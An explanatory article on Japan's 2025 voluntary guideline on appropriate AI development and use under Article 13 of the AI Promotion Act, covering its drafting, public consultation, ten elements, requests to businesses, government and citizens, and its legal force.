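# Japan's guideline on appropriate AI development and use under Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act

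## The 2025 Act and the drafting of the guideline, up to December 2025

The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) is the Japanese government's general guidance on how organisations and individuals should develop and use AI. The Headquarters, which consists of the Prime Minister and all other cabinet ministers, adopted it on 19 December 2025 under Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act, Japan's first law devoted to AI. Compliance is voluntary. The guideline covers Japanese and foreign companies, research institutes, national and local government, and citizens. Its aim is "appropriateness" (適正性). The drafters deliberately did not set a single definition or standard for this term, and instead listed ten elements to consider, including safety, transparency, fair competition and innovation. Government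 translations call the statute the "AI Act", so it can be confused with the European Union's far stricter law of the same name.

### Earlier guidance and the Hiroshima AI Process

Japanese ministries had been issuing voluntary AI guidance since 2017. Iino (飯野, 2024) outlined its history in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, an economy ministry presentation. The communications ministry issued guidelines for AI development in July 2017, and the Cabinet Office issued the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019. Further ministry guidelines on AI use and AI governance followed. The Social Principles argued that AI can bring society great benefits and that, because its effects reach so far, society has to develop and introduce it appropriately. This argument recurs in the later documents. In May 2023, with generative AI spreading, the government's AI Strategy Council added that promotion needed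 "guardrails" against risk. The communications and economy ministries then issued the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, a practical manual much more detailed than the 2025 guideline.

Japan was meanwhile pursuing the same approach abroad. The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. By the end of that year, the process had produced a policy framework for advanced AI, including guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. A Friends Group of supportive governments followed in May 2024, and since February 2025 developers have been able to publish their own accounts of how they follow the code through a reporting framework. By December 2025, according to the guideline, the Friends Group had 60 member countries and regions, and 24 organisations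 had submitted reports. The number of reporting organisations is the better measure of practical reach, because reporting takes work and disclosure, whereas a government can join the group by supporting the spirit of the process.

### The AI Promotion Act

In December 2024 the government sent an outline of its bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）の概要* (published 2025), to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the office that vets government bills. One of the outline's four basic principles was to ensure that people research, develop and use AI by transparent and appropriate methods. A longer paper followed in January, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） 内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025). It first described the characteristics of AI and the need for a new law specific to it, then went through the bill article by article.

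The outline had set transparency and appropriateness side by side. The enacted text, available in Japanese and English in Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), makes transparency a means of achieving appropriateness. Under Article 3(4), the state must ensure transparency in the process of AI development and use, and take other necessary measures, to achieve "appropriate implementation". The reason given is that AI developed or used for wrongful purposes or by improper methods may encourage crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other injuries to citizens' rights.

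The Diet passed the Act on 28 May 2025. It was promulgated on 4 June and came fully into force on 1 September. According to the Cabinet Office's page *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, the Act was introduced because Japan lags in developing and using AI and many citizens feel uneasy about the risks. Article 1 emphasises promotion, defining the Act's purpose as advancing AI research, development and use in a comprehensive and planned way to benefit citizens' lives and the economy.

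The Act's 28 articles fall into four chapters, covering general provisions, basic measures, the AI Basic Plan and the Headquarters. Under the commencement clause in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), the chapters on the plan and the Headquarters took effect later than the rest. The state's duty to prepare guidelines therefore began in June, about three months before the Headquarters, which would adopt them, could be established. Another supplementary clause requires the government to review how the Act is working and take any measures it finds necessary, but sets no date.

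Articles 4 to 8 give responsibilities to five groups, and the guideline takes its list of addressees from them. The national government has to draw up and carry out AI policy and promote AI in its own administration. Local governments have to devise measures suited to their areas. R&D institutes, meaning universities and other bodies that research and develop AI, should endeavour to advance research, spread the results and train specialists. Utilization business operators, the Act's term for businesses that develop or provide AI-based products or services or use AI in their work, should endeavour to raise efficiency and create new industries. Citizens should endeavour to deepen their understanding of AI. Businesses "must cooperate" with government measures, whereas institutes and citizens need only endeavour to do so.

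### The wording of Article 13

Article 13 is a single sentence, and its subject is "the national government" (国). It places no duty on companies, institutes or citizens. It also does not set a deadline for the guidelines, list their contents or name the body that should write them. The Headquarters took on that task, consistent with Article 20, which gives it the general role of planning and coordinating important AI measures.

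The purpose of Article 13 is "to ensure the appropriate implementation" of AI research, development and use. The same Japanese phrase appears in Article 3(4), so the harms named there are the natural guide to what Article 13 is for. The state is to establish guidelines, the only measure the article names, and "take other necessary measures".

Article 13 requires the guideline to be "in accordance with the purport of the international norms". Purport (趣旨) means the general sense of a text, so the government can follow an international document without copying its provisions. The article does not specify which norms count. The guideline's footnotes cite the Hiroshima code of conduct and guiding principles, and give ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as an example of a technical standard. Japan helped make the Hiroshima texts, which took shape while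 it chaired the G7, and Article 17 directs the state to take an active part in making such norms.

Both houses of the Diet also attached supplementary resolutions to the bill, which are non-binding statements of how they expect the government to apply a law. The Cabinet Office's *「指針骨子」に対する意見募集の結果概要* (2025) records that participants in the later consultation drew on these resolutions. One cited them as calling for the fullest use of the Hiroshima reporting framework and similar norms. Another quoted a passage saying that officials who investigate, guide and advise businesses should respect trade secrets and intellectual property, and avoid excessive burdens or demands for disclosure. That passage concerns the state's powers under Article 16 more than its guidelines, but it still influenced the drafting, as the Cabinet Office responded with a footnote on protecting trade secrets.

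### From outline to final text

An expert panel under Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, began work on 19 September 2025. The Headquarters approved an outline at its second meeting, and the Cabinet Office invited comments on it from 21 to 27 November (*人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針骨子に関する御意見の募集について*, 2025). The Cabinet Office's outline, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針骨子*, already contained the ten elements, the four basic policies and the decision not to define appropriateness, leaving mostly the wording to be settled.

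The November round brought 352 comments, 298 of them from individuals. On 5 December the panel discussed a full draft, and the Cabinet Office opened it for comment from that day until 11 December. The Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩ指針（案）」に対する意見募集の結果概要* (2025) reports 377 comments for this round, 308 of them from individuals.

One week each time was short by the government's recent standards. The consultation on the AI Guidelines for Business lasted 31 days and drew nearly 4,000 comments, according to the communications and economy ministries' *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方* (2024). The AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI regulation allowed about four weeks for comments on a draft interim report and received 4,557, according to their *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025). In *「人工知能基本計画骨子」「人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針骨子」に対する意見* (2025), the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association (日本新聞協会)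 objected to the November timetable and doubted that the government meant to respect public opinion at all. It raised the objection in its remarks on the AI Basic Plan, whose outline was out for comment in the same week.

The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business group, supported a voluntary approach in *「人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針（案）」に対する意見書* (2025), but argued that such an approach depends on working with industry, which a one-week comment period does not allow. It asked for a month-long period and an explanation of how the November comments had changed the text. The Cabinet Office replied that it had to finish within the year and had held two rounds of comments to make up for the short periods.

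The comments changed the text, in one place substantially. Under the outline, humans themselves were to make the decisions whenever AI was in use. A commenter objected that this would make people a bottleneck in a country short of workers, and that AI decisions might soon be more accurate than human ones. The final version is considerably weaker than the outline on this point. A human makes the final decision on the scope and conditions of AI use, and an organisation can let a system decide individual cases within those limits.

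The outline had nothing on labelling AI-generated content. In November, commenters described a town whose official account had warned residents about a bear because of an AI-generated picture. The December draft accordingly asked businesses to work on technology for identifying AI output, such as digital watermarks, and to implement it "as necessary". Many commenters then wanted this to be mandatory, and one cited fakes that circulated after an earthquake off Aomori on 8 December. The Japan Association of New Economy doubted that the provision should be added in such a brief consultation. The Cabinet Office kept "as necessary" because it thought businesses' own efforts should come first, and added provenance management (records of where content came from) to the examples.

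Under the December draft, a business that received a request to disclose its training data would judge whether disclosure was necessary and respond appropriately. Rights holders thought this left too much to the business, while an opposing comment held that neither Japanese law nor any international agreement supported such a request. The final footnote says it is desirable for the business to respond as far as possible. The trade-secret language was originally added to protect companies, but in the final footnote a business is expected, though not required, to consider the request sincerely and discuss it even where the data are a trade secret.

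The final text is somewhat less favourable to rights holders on payment than the outline was. The outline included a request that AI businesses in general work towards a system for returning profits to holders of intellectual property and other data. The final text limits this request to businesses whose AI has a large social impact, and the others are requested only to keep up communication with data holders. The published replies give no reason for the change, but they state that the passage is not meant to promote compulsory licensing.

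The smaller changes mostly have a recorded reason:

| Subject | Outline, November 2025 | Final text, December 2025 | Reason in the published replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | No harm to life, body or property | Also covers freedom and honour, for example against deepfake threats | A commenter asked for both, following criminal law |
| Security | Ensure security | Ensure security "appropriately" | A commenter noted that other elements had such a qualifier |
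| Privacy | Respect and protect privacy | Adds personal information and compliance with data protection law | None |
| Company governance | Processes for handling risk | Adds maximising the benefits of AI | A commenter found only risk in the passage |
| Government accountability | Applies when agencies use AI | Wording can also cover developing and providing AI | A commenter pointed out the gap |
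| Citizens' literacy | Understand the source, accuracy and generation process of information | Drops the generation process | Ordinary users might think they needed technical knowledge |

Other requests failed. In *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針（案）に対する意見* (2025), the newspaper association wanted to remove the words limiting disclosure to what is "technically feasible", since AI systems are often black boxes even to their makers, but the limit stayed. Commenters in both rounds called for penalties, and one argued that years of soft law (official guidance without legal sanctions) had failed to stop deepfakes and criminal use. The Cabinet Office answered that existing laws remain the basis for dealing with AI risks and that it would keep the system under review.

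Members of the expert panel also had doubts about whether the text would work. According to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第３回）議事概要* (2025), Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC expected disputes over how much effort counts as appropriate, and wanted clear benefits for companies that could demonstrate that effort. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, asked for the guideline to be linked to government procurement and for continuous monitoring of how far people follow it. The final text contains no mechanism for measuring compliance.

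The panel left the last edits to Matsuo. On 19 December the Headquarters approved the guideline as proposed, together with the draft AI Basic Plan, at a ten-minute meeting. According to the minutes (人工知能戦略本部, 2025), ministers spoke mainly about the plan and their own AI projects. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi closed with seven instructions, which covered matters such as AI for civil servants, investment and a larger AI Safety Institute, but not the guideline.

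## What the guideline asks of companies, government and citizens

The adopted guideline has four parts. Part 1 is for everyone and contains the ten elements and four basic policies. Part 2 is for businesses and R&D institutes, Part 3 for national and local government, and Part 4 for citizens. All of them should understand the elements and act on the matters in their own part to a degree that suits their size and position, the risks of the AI, and the technology and knowledge available at the time.

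The English version from the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters is a provisional translation, and it sometimes makes distinctions that the Japanese text does not. In English, businesses "should" address the matters in Part 2 while institutes "shall", but the Japanese uses the same verb for both (取り組む, to work on). The English also "invites" everyone to understand the elements and "requires" them to respond at a suitable level, where the Japanese uses one expression for both, 求められる, which calls for action without specifying a legal duty. The translation uses "stakeholders" both for the five groups with responsibilities under the Act and for the people and organisations that AI affects, although the Japanese has separate terms for them (主体 and ステークホルダー).

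### Appropriateness and its ten elements

The guideline leaves appropriateness undefined because the risks of AI change with new technology, unknown risks may appear, and society may come to accept more risk or less. Its examples of risks include hallucination (plausible but false output), disinformation, crime, excessive dependence on AI, job insecurity, environmental burden and cyberattacks. Each organisation should work out for itself what level of appropriateness is suitable, and reach it. The Japanese text rules out a single definition and an "absolute level" (絶対的な水準) of appropriateness, but the English version omits "absolute" and so appears to rule out any level at all.

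This flexibility leaves companies to decide how much AI governance is enough. One commenter on the outline wrote that making this decision had become a burden and was holding back innovation, and asked for a law with minimum duties and penalties. The Cabinet Office answered that the government would keep AI governance under review and work to lower the barriers to adopting AI. When asked in December what "reasonable limits" meant, it replied that this depends on each organisation's role and the degree of risk in each case.

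| Element | What the guideline asks for |
|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Respect dignity and fundamental rights, obey the law, and respect diversity so that everyone can benefit. Humans make the final decision on the scope and conditions of AI use |
| Fairness | Avoid causing or encouraging unjustified bias or discrimination, including gender gaps |
| Safety | Avoid harm to life, body, property, freedom or honour |
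| Transparency | Disclose information as far as necessary and technically feasible, and make later verification possible |
| Accountability | Make clear who is responsible and set up ways to meet that responsibility, within reasonable limits |
| Security | Reduce the risk that malicious manipulation makes AI misbehave or stop |
| Privacy and personal information | Protect privacy according to the importance of the data, and obey data protection law |
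| Fair competition | Prevent unfair dealing, including improper data collection, where a few hold most AI resources |
| AI literacy | Learn enough to maximise benefits and limit risks, and keep a sense of ethics |
| Innovation | Promote innovation sustainably, develop AI for social problems, and remove obstacles to AI use |

The elements build on the 2019 Social Principles. The guideline does not limit fairness and safety with words such as "reasonable" or "feasible", although the general rule about a suitable level still applies to them. Innovation is the only one of the ten elements that favours more AI use. Including it makes promoting AI part of what the guideline means by "appropriate", in keeping with the purpose of the Act.

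The rule that humans decide the scope and conditions of AI use is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because users may go beyond what the developer planned. A December commenter feared that developers would have to design for every possible use. The Cabinet Office replied by pointing to the information that businesses should give users, which suggests that a developer can satisfy much of the rule by explaining proper use. Part 4 is stricter with citizens, who should make decisions under human judgement and responsibility whenever they use AI. A bank could let an AI system approve small loans within set limits, but a customer who consults a chatbot about a loan should still make the decision personally.

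On transparency, the English text limits both disclosure and later verification to "what is necessary and technically feasible". In the Japanese text, the limit most naturally applies only to disclosure. The difference matters because a developer that cannot explain how its model reached an answer could still keep records that let someone check afterwards what happened. A footnote adds that it is important to advance understanding of how AI turns input into output.

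The newspaper association wanted "technically feasible" removed from the transparency element. It also wanted accountability judged only from institutional and social perspectives, but the guideline kept the technical perspective as well. A footnote defines accountability as taking responsibility for one's actions and acting on that responsibility, so an explanation alone would not be enough. The association welcomed the fair-competition element but asked the government to confirm that "collection" includes crawlers, programs that automatically copy web pages without an explicit contract. The adopted text does not mention crawlers.

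### The four basic policies

The risk-based approach means identifying and evaluating risks, then choosing measures based on the field of use, its purpose and the likely impact. The guideline does not sort uses into risk classes. A footnote describes it as desirable to combine internal tests with independent external ones, using methods such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. In reply to a commenter who read this as advice on security, the Cabinet Office said it covers every kind of risk, including unfairness and harm to people.

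Under the policy on stakeholder involvement, those affected by AI are to take an active part in its governance and work with others on problems. They include data holders and people who handle AI output, even if they are not directly involved in using the system. The wording describes the role of the affected parties and places no general duty on companies to consult them. Under Part 2, continuing communication is expected only with data holders.

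Life-cycle governance treats research, development and deployment as one process, because these stages are close together in AI. It aims to keep risks at a level acceptable to those affected while maximising benefits. An agile response means repeating a cycle of planning, acting, evaluating and improving, because AI changes quickly and its behaviour is hard to predict or explain.

### Companies and research institutes

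Part 2 begins with businesses, including those overseas, that develop or provide AI-based products and services. Article 7 of the Act also counts a business that only uses AI in its work as a utilization business operator. A commenter warned that such users might conclude from the draft that they had nothing to do. The Cabinet Office replied that Part 2 covers them too, because a footnote refers to Article 7. It did not change the sentence, so someone who reads only the guideline could easily miss that these users are covered.

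Part 2 applies to R&D institutes when they provide AI they have developed to third parties, so only Part 1 applies to a laboratory that keeps a model for its own research. For universities, a footnote calls for consideration of researchers' autonomy and other characteristics of university research. It cites Article 6(2) of the Act, which, as translated by Japanese Law Translation, requires national and local government to respect that autonomy when they make AI policy involving universities. The footnote does not exempt universities from any particular matter.

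**Governance.** An organisation should set up processes to identify, assess and deal with risks from design to deployment, and keep improving those processes. Senior management should take part in monitoring and evaluation, and staff should receive training. A footnote recommends adapting the controls an organisation already has for other IT systems. Another suggests using the Hiroshima reporting framework and management systems based on standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. It says that disclosing such work can raise corporate value and bring a competitive advantage, but it offers no government benefit and does not ask for certification.

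**Transparency.** Businesses and institutes should be able to explain, within reasonable limits, where training data came from and what their systems produce, including how they protect intellectual property and privacy. A footnote states without qualification that they display the websites or other information an AI output relied on. It is softer on requests to disclose training data, where a response is only "desirable". Sincere discussion of such requests is "expected", even when they involve trade secrets or the link between data and output is technically hard to trace.

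The footnote does not specify who may make a request, how detailed the answer should be or when it is due. One industry commenter argued that training sets are often expensive and proprietary, and that disclosure should focus on high-risk uses and on general information that helps consumers understand a tool. Rights holders want enough detail to find out whether a developer used their work. The wording favours them on whether a company should engage with a request, but largely lets the company decide how much to disclose.

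Providers should also give users the information they need to use the system properly, including how it works, its limits, prohibited uses, the policy for collecting training data and warnings about unreliable output. A footnote adds to this list a contact point for enquiries and warnings against conduct that could lead to unfair bias in hiring or staff evaluation.

**Safety.** Businesses and institutes should identify the risk that people will misuse their AI for cyberattacks, fraud and other crimes, and take suitable measures. They should also use the latest technology to prevent malfunctions and to reduce hallucination, biased output, disinformation and deepfakes, including sexually altered images. One commenter wanted developers to remove child sexual abuse images from training data, arguing that any output filter can be circumvented, but the adopted passage covers only output and operation.

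Companies need to implement ways of identifying AI-generated content only "as necessary", and the guideline's examples include APIs (interfaces through which software systems exchange data). The guideline does not ask for visible labels, so a hidden watermark that only software can detect would fit its wording. A commenter objected that such a mark is useless in a disaster, when an elderly person without technical knowledge needs to recognise a fake at a glance.

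The guideline asks those who operate AI systems or provide AI services to prepare a business continuity plan for failures, covering both routine preparation and emergency procedures. This is one of the most concrete requests in the document, and a company can easily check whether it has such a plan. When a commenter asked what size of business needs one, the Cabinet Office answered that a plan is important regardless of industry or size. A small firm's plan could presumably be simple.

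The guideline describes a cycle in which good data make AI more reliable, and reliable AI encourages new creative work. For this reason, it asks for continued communication with data holders. It also asks businesses whose AI has a large social impact to work on returning benefits to data holders and to look for ways to let people create with peace of mind. The guideline does not define "large social impact", so each company has to decide for itself whether it qualifies.

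Commenters disagreed about whether payment was the right aim. One argued that any single work is a tiny share of the billions of sources behind a large model, and that finding and paying each rights holder would cost more than the research was worth and shut out newcomers. Another wrote that rights holders needed the power to refuse training and see the datasets, because a share of the proceeds makes sense only for people who agreed to contribute. The adopted text addresses payment but has no provision for refusal. After a commenter raised medical and scientific data, the Cabinet Office confirmed that the passage also covers fields outside the creative industries.

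### National and local government

The national government should act on all of Part 3. Local governments should do what is necessary in their own circumstances, since their resources and problems differ. Both should also follow Part 2 when they develop or provide AI.

Government should lead by using AI itself and publicising examples and lessons. It should use public procurement to give developers opportunities to test and demonstrate their products. It should also raise AI literacy among its staff and the public through training for working adults and material on the basic use and pitfalls of generative AI.

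The national government should keep the guideline and related guidance under review. Other guidelines have to be consistent with this one and easy for businesses and citizens to understand. This passage seems meant to settle how the guideline relates to the more detailed AI Guidelines for Business. When a commenter suggested describing the business guidelines as a practical elaboration of the new guideline, the Cabinet Office referred the commenter to this passage. But the adopted text does not name the business guidelines, so a company has to infer that they are still in use and rank below the new one.

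Uncertainty over liability can discourage people from using AI. The guideline therefore asks the government to set out the legal issues over who is responsible when problems occur, and to clarify how the law is interpreted as far as court precedents and other material allow. This would help when a developer, a service provider and a user blame one another. The guideline does not allocate liability among them.

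When agencies use AI, they should manage its risks to the standard that public administration requires and keep the basis for decisions as clear as possible. A commenter on the outline feared that "as possible" would let officials cite technical limits to avoid explaining themselves, and proposed independent checks involving AISI, the AI Safety Institute. The adopted text does not include such checks. Each ministry and agency should appoint an officer responsible for AI governance, and local governments should make clear who is responsible for proper use and risk management. For generative AI, separate government rules of May 2025 already provide for a chief AI officer in each ministry. For other kinds of AI, according to a footnote, it is desirable to name someone as necessary.

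### Citizens

Under the guideline, citizens should obey the law when they use AI, and try to understand its ethical, legal, human rights and safety issues as well as its convenience. They should learn how AI works, understand the source and accuracy of the information it gives them, and not use it for unjustified discrimination, slander or disinformation. They should also use AI-generated text, images, audio and video in "socially and legally appropriate ways".

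The duty to obey the law is not new, and "socially appropriate" is vague. One commenter asked how people could know what to comply with when Japan had almost no laws specific to AI. Another thought that developers should first have to build systems that do not break the law, and that if users must still bear responsibility, the state should license users as it does drivers. The Cabinet Office pointed to the safety measures in Part 2. How useful Part 4 is in practice probably depends on the education that government is supposed to provide under Part 3, because few people will learn to check an AI system's sources from one sentence in a guideline.

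### An illustration: screening job applicants

Suppose a software firm in Japan uses a foreign company's language model to build a tool that scores job applicants, then sells the tool to employers. This hypothetical case applies the text of the guideline, which includes no similar worked example.

Part 2 covers the foreign company as an overseas business that provides AI. The company would tell the software firm about the model's limits, its prohibited uses and the company's own policy for collecting training data. It would also test the model for bias, ideally with outside testers. If a publisher asked whether its articles were in the training data, the company would respond as far as possible, and would still discuss the request if it considered the data a trade secret. If its model had a large social impact, the company would also work on ways to return benefits to data holders.

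The software firm comes under Part 2 as the developer and provider of the tool. Its main concern under the fairness element is that the tool might score women lower without justification. It could test pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, correct any gap in the scores and repeat the test after each model update. It would keep records for later checks, warn employers about unfair bias in hiring and give them a contact point. Its continuity plan would cover a failure of the foreign company's service. It could explain the origin of the training data only as far as its supplier had disclosed it.

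On the Cabinet Office's reading, Part 2 also applies to an employer that uses the tool. Its managers would decide which vacancies the tool may screen for and whether it may reject anyone automatically. The human-centricity element permits automatic rejection within limits that people have set. But individual recruiters also come under Part 4, as citizens using AI, and that part calls for decisions under human judgement. The guideline does not explain how to reconcile these passages, so the cautious course would be for a person to review rejections. The employer would also train its recruiters and follow data protection law.

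The applicants are affected parties, even though they never use the tool. The passage on explainability supports giving them some explanation of a score, within reasonable limits, but the detailed information about the system goes to its user, the employer. The guideline contains no specific request that the employer tell applicants that AI screened them or offer them a human review.

### What the text leaves out

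The guideline has no capability thresholds. Under it, a developer of the most advanced models and a firm with a simple chatbot should address the same five matters, each at a suitable level. Only one passage, on benefits for data holders, singles out more powerful companies, and it does so based on social impact rather than model capability.

The guideline also doesn't provide for reporting incidents to the government. A company should plan for failures and recover from them, but need not tell anyone outside. One commenter wanted a body to which citizens could report problems, and the Cabinet Office replied by referring to companies' own contact points. According to the minutes of the panel's December meeting, Naganuma of NEC favoured a system that would give companies credit for voluntary transparency and risk reduction, in addition to accident reports. The adopted text establishes neither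 the credit system nor accident reporting. It calls red teaming and independent external tests only "desirable" and sets no minimum testing before release.

The guideline does not specifically address catastrophic risks. Its passage on misuse names cyberattacks and fraud but not biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which fall under the general category of crimes and other illegal acts. Its closest request on loss of control is to prevent unintended operation and malfunction, which would apply equally to a faulty customer-service system. It does not discuss AI that evades human oversight, or when a developer should withhold or shut down a dangerous model. A developer could identify these risks under the guideline's risk-based approach, but would need other guidance on what to test and when to stop.

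## Legal force and the link to the AI Basic Plan, December 2025 to summer 2026

A company does not break the law by ignoring the guideline. Article 13 places its only duty on the state, and the Act has no penalties. The guideline's stated purpose is to encourage "voluntary and proactive efforts" (自主的かつ能動的な取組). The health ministry repeated this phrase on 3 March 2026, in a letter asking the Japan Hospital Association to tell its members about the guideline. The letter did not ask hospitals to report whether they followed it. But the Act obliges companies to cooperate with government measures and requires the state to study cases of harm, and both provisions could give the guideline some indirect influence.

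### "Shall" and "required" in the English translation

The provisional English translation makes the guideline sound more binding than it is. Japanese statutes usually express an obligation with しなければならない ("must"), as in Article 7 of the Act, which requires businesses to cooperate with government measures. The guideline's Japanese text never uses this form. Most of its sentences end in a plain verb, which in a Japanese policy document describes what an organisation does or will do. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters often used "shall" for these sentences in the translation.

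| Subject | Japanese | Provisional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Business continuity plan | 策定する (draw up) | "shall establish" |
| AI governance officer in each ministry | 任命する (appoint) | "shall appoint" |
| Citizens and the law | 遵守する (comply) | "shall comply" |
| Affected parties in AI governance | 関与し (take part) | "shall actively participate" |
| Returning benefits to data holders | 努める (endeavour) | "shall endeavor" |
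| Government and public AI literacy | 求められる (is called for) | "are required to promote" |

In Japanese Law Translation's English version of Article 13, the state "is to establish guidelines." This wording can look mild, so someone who compares it with the English text of the guideline could conclude that the guideline is stricter than the law behind it.

The Japanese wording shows how firmly the government wants something done. A plain verb such as 策定する ("formulate") is firmer than 努める ("endeavour"), which asks only for effort, and 望ましい ("desirable") is softer still. A company can use these differences to set priorities, for instance by drawing up a continuity plan before it works on payments to data holders, but it would be wrong to tell its head office that Japanese law requires the plan. The translation has a note that refers readers to the original for accuracy, and they need the original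 for questions of obligation.

### The duty to cooperate under Article 7

Article 7 is the main provision of the Act that applies directly to companies. Under it, they "must cooperate" with measures that the national government implements under Article 4 and local governments implement under Article 5. Guidelines are one of the state's measures under Article 13, so the duty arguably extends to the guideline.

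Even on that reading, the duty adds little. The measure is a request for voluntary effort, so a duty to cooperate with it can hardly make each item compulsory. The duty might mean that a company should consider the guideline seriously and answer reasonable questions from officials. The Act does not define cooperation or provide for orders or fines against a company that refuses.

Article 25 also allows the Headquarters to request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and certain public corporations. If it finds this "particularly necessary", it may ask anyone else to cooperate, which would include a private AI developer. Here too, there is no sanction for refusing.

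### Article 16 and the question of naming companies

Under Article 16, the state must collect information on AI trends at home and abroad, analyse cases in which improper AI development or use has infringed citizens' rights, and consider responses to them. Based on the results, it must give guidance, advice and information to institutes, businesses and other people, "or take other necessary measures". The guideline would be a natural reference for such advice. For example, officials looking into sexual deepfakes could point a provider to the passage on preventing harmful output.

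Article 16 does not authorise officials to enter premises, seize records or order a company to change its product. Under Article 32 of Japan's Administrative Procedure Act, administrative guidance depends on the recipient's voluntary cooperation, and officials may not treat people unfavourably for not following it.

Some summaries of the Act describe Article 16 as a power to name violators, which fits an earlier plan for the bill better than the enacted text. In January 2025, officials said the bill would allow the government to disclose the names of businesses that used AI for malicious purposes such as crime or human rights violations, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Disclose Names of Malicious AI Biz*. Under the plan described in Jiji's Japanese report, the government would investigate serious cases that existing laws could not handle, guide and advise the business, and then be able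 to publish its name. It would also inform the public to keep users safe. The plan already ruled out penalties and improvement orders.

Article 16 covers investigation, guidance and advice, but does not mention publishing names. The governance sections of the December 2025 and July 2026 AI Basic Plans do not mention it either, and describe Article 16 in terms of research, studies and responses to risk. The government could still argue that a public warning naming a dangerous service counts as providing information or as another "necessary measure". Naming a company to punish it for rejecting advice would be harder to defend, given the rule in the Administrative Procedure Act. Article 16 may therefore permit naming, but does not expressly authorise it.

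### Courts, regulators, procurement and contracts

One Asia Lawyers Group advises companies to take the guideline seriously even though it carries no sanctions. Its 2026 newsletter on Japan's AI law, *日本の AI 法制*, calls it a mistake to think that companies need do nothing because there is no hard law. The firm says the guideline and the AI Guidelines for Business (version 1.2, 31 March 2026) fill the gaps in the statute and shape a practical code of conduct. This is a professional opinion about prudent behaviour and does not show that a court or regulator has treated the guideline as a legal standard.

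A court could still consider the guideline in a negligence case, where Japanese courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable steps to avoid it. An injured person could cite the guideline to show which precautions the government considered reasonable. It would be stronger evidence on specific requests, such as a continuity plan or a warning about unreliable output, than on fairness or accountability, for which it deliberately sets no absolute level. A defendant could also cite the guideline, along with records of its own risk assessments, as evidence of care.

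The government treated liability as unresolved even with the guideline in place. The first AI Basic Plan listed civil liability for AI accidents as a matter to study, with the economy ministry leading the work. The June 2026 draft of the second plan called for continued study of how to divide responsibility, this time with autonomous AI agents in mind and the Cabinet Office in charge.

Regulators cannot fine a company for departing from the guideline, but they can use its ideas in guidance for their own sectors or refer to it when judging whether a company has broken a law they enforce. According to the second plan, the government has prepared other guidelines consistent with this one, so it already has some influence on official guidance.

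Public procurement could give the guideline more force, as Ikegai had suggested to the expert panel. By July 2026 the government was providing its own AI platform, GENAI, to 180,000 employees, and a company supplying AI for a platform of that size would have a strong commercial reason to meet any condition in the contract. The plans call for "appropriate" procurement, but neither their passages on buying AI nor the guideline itself makes compliance with the guideline a condition.

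Private parties can create binding obligations by contract without a government decision. A hospital could require its AI supplier to maintain a continuity plan and provide a contact point, and could sue for breach of contract if the supplier did neither. A clause that only promised "appropriate" AI in line with the guideline would invite a dispute over what that meant, so the parties would do better to list the supplier's tasks.

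Existing laws bind companies whether or not they follow the guideline. A developer that mishandles personal information can violate the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, and copyright and criminal law also apply to AI. According to the June 2026 draft of the second plan, a pending bill on personal information would allow certain data transfers without consent if the data are used only for AI development that counts as producing statistics. It would also introduce monetary penalties for businesses that broke the duties attached to this exception. For a company that trains models on personal data, the bill posed a greater legal risk than anything in the guideline.

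### The guideline and the first AI Basic Plan

Article 18 is the legal basis for the AI Basic Plan and sets the procedure for adopting it. The Headquarters prepares a draft, the Prime Minister seeks a Cabinet decision on it, and the Prime Minister then publishes the plan without delay. Any change to the plan must follow the same procedure. Article 13 sets no such procedure for the guideline, so it was complete once the Headquarters adopted it on 19 December 2025. The Headquarters approved the plan at the same meeting, but the plan still needed a Cabinet decision, which came on 23 December. In practice, the same ministers made both decisions, because the Headquarters includes the whole Cabinet.

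The guideline describes good conduct for everyone who develops or uses AI, while the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) is a work programme for the government that assigns each task to particular ministries. The Cabinet's approval gives those ministries a mandate, but the plan creates no new duties for companies.

The plan gives the government several tasks that match requests in the guideline. The guideline asks developers to work on technology for identifying AI output, and the plan has the communications ministry and others support such technology. The guideline also asks some businesses to work on returning benefits to data holders, while the plan commits the government to promoting payment to content holders and setting up a consultation service on infringement by generative AI. To support the independent testing that the guideline calls desirable, the plan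 would strengthen AISI and roughly double its staff. The plan used Britain's AI Security Institute, which had about 200 people, as its benchmark.

One item in the plan's section on AI governance has the Cabinet Office and other ministries prepare "guidelines based on Article 13" and other guidance, and ensure "thorough dissemination to stakeholders". It describes companies' efforts as voluntary. It does not name the guideline or mention that the Headquarters had adopted it four days earlier. The health ministry's letter to the hospital association is an example of the promised dissemination.

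A second link is clearer in the Japanese text. Under the Japanese draft that the Headquarters approved, the government would set out its basic approach to encouraging voluntary efforts and then strengthen AISI in light of that approach. The English version mentions both steps but does not connect them. Another item gives AISI a central role in evaluating the "broader appropriateness" of AI models as well as their safety. "Appropriateness" is the guideline's central term, so AISI could eventually make it more technically specific. The plan did not tell AISI to certify companies or check whether they follow the guideline.

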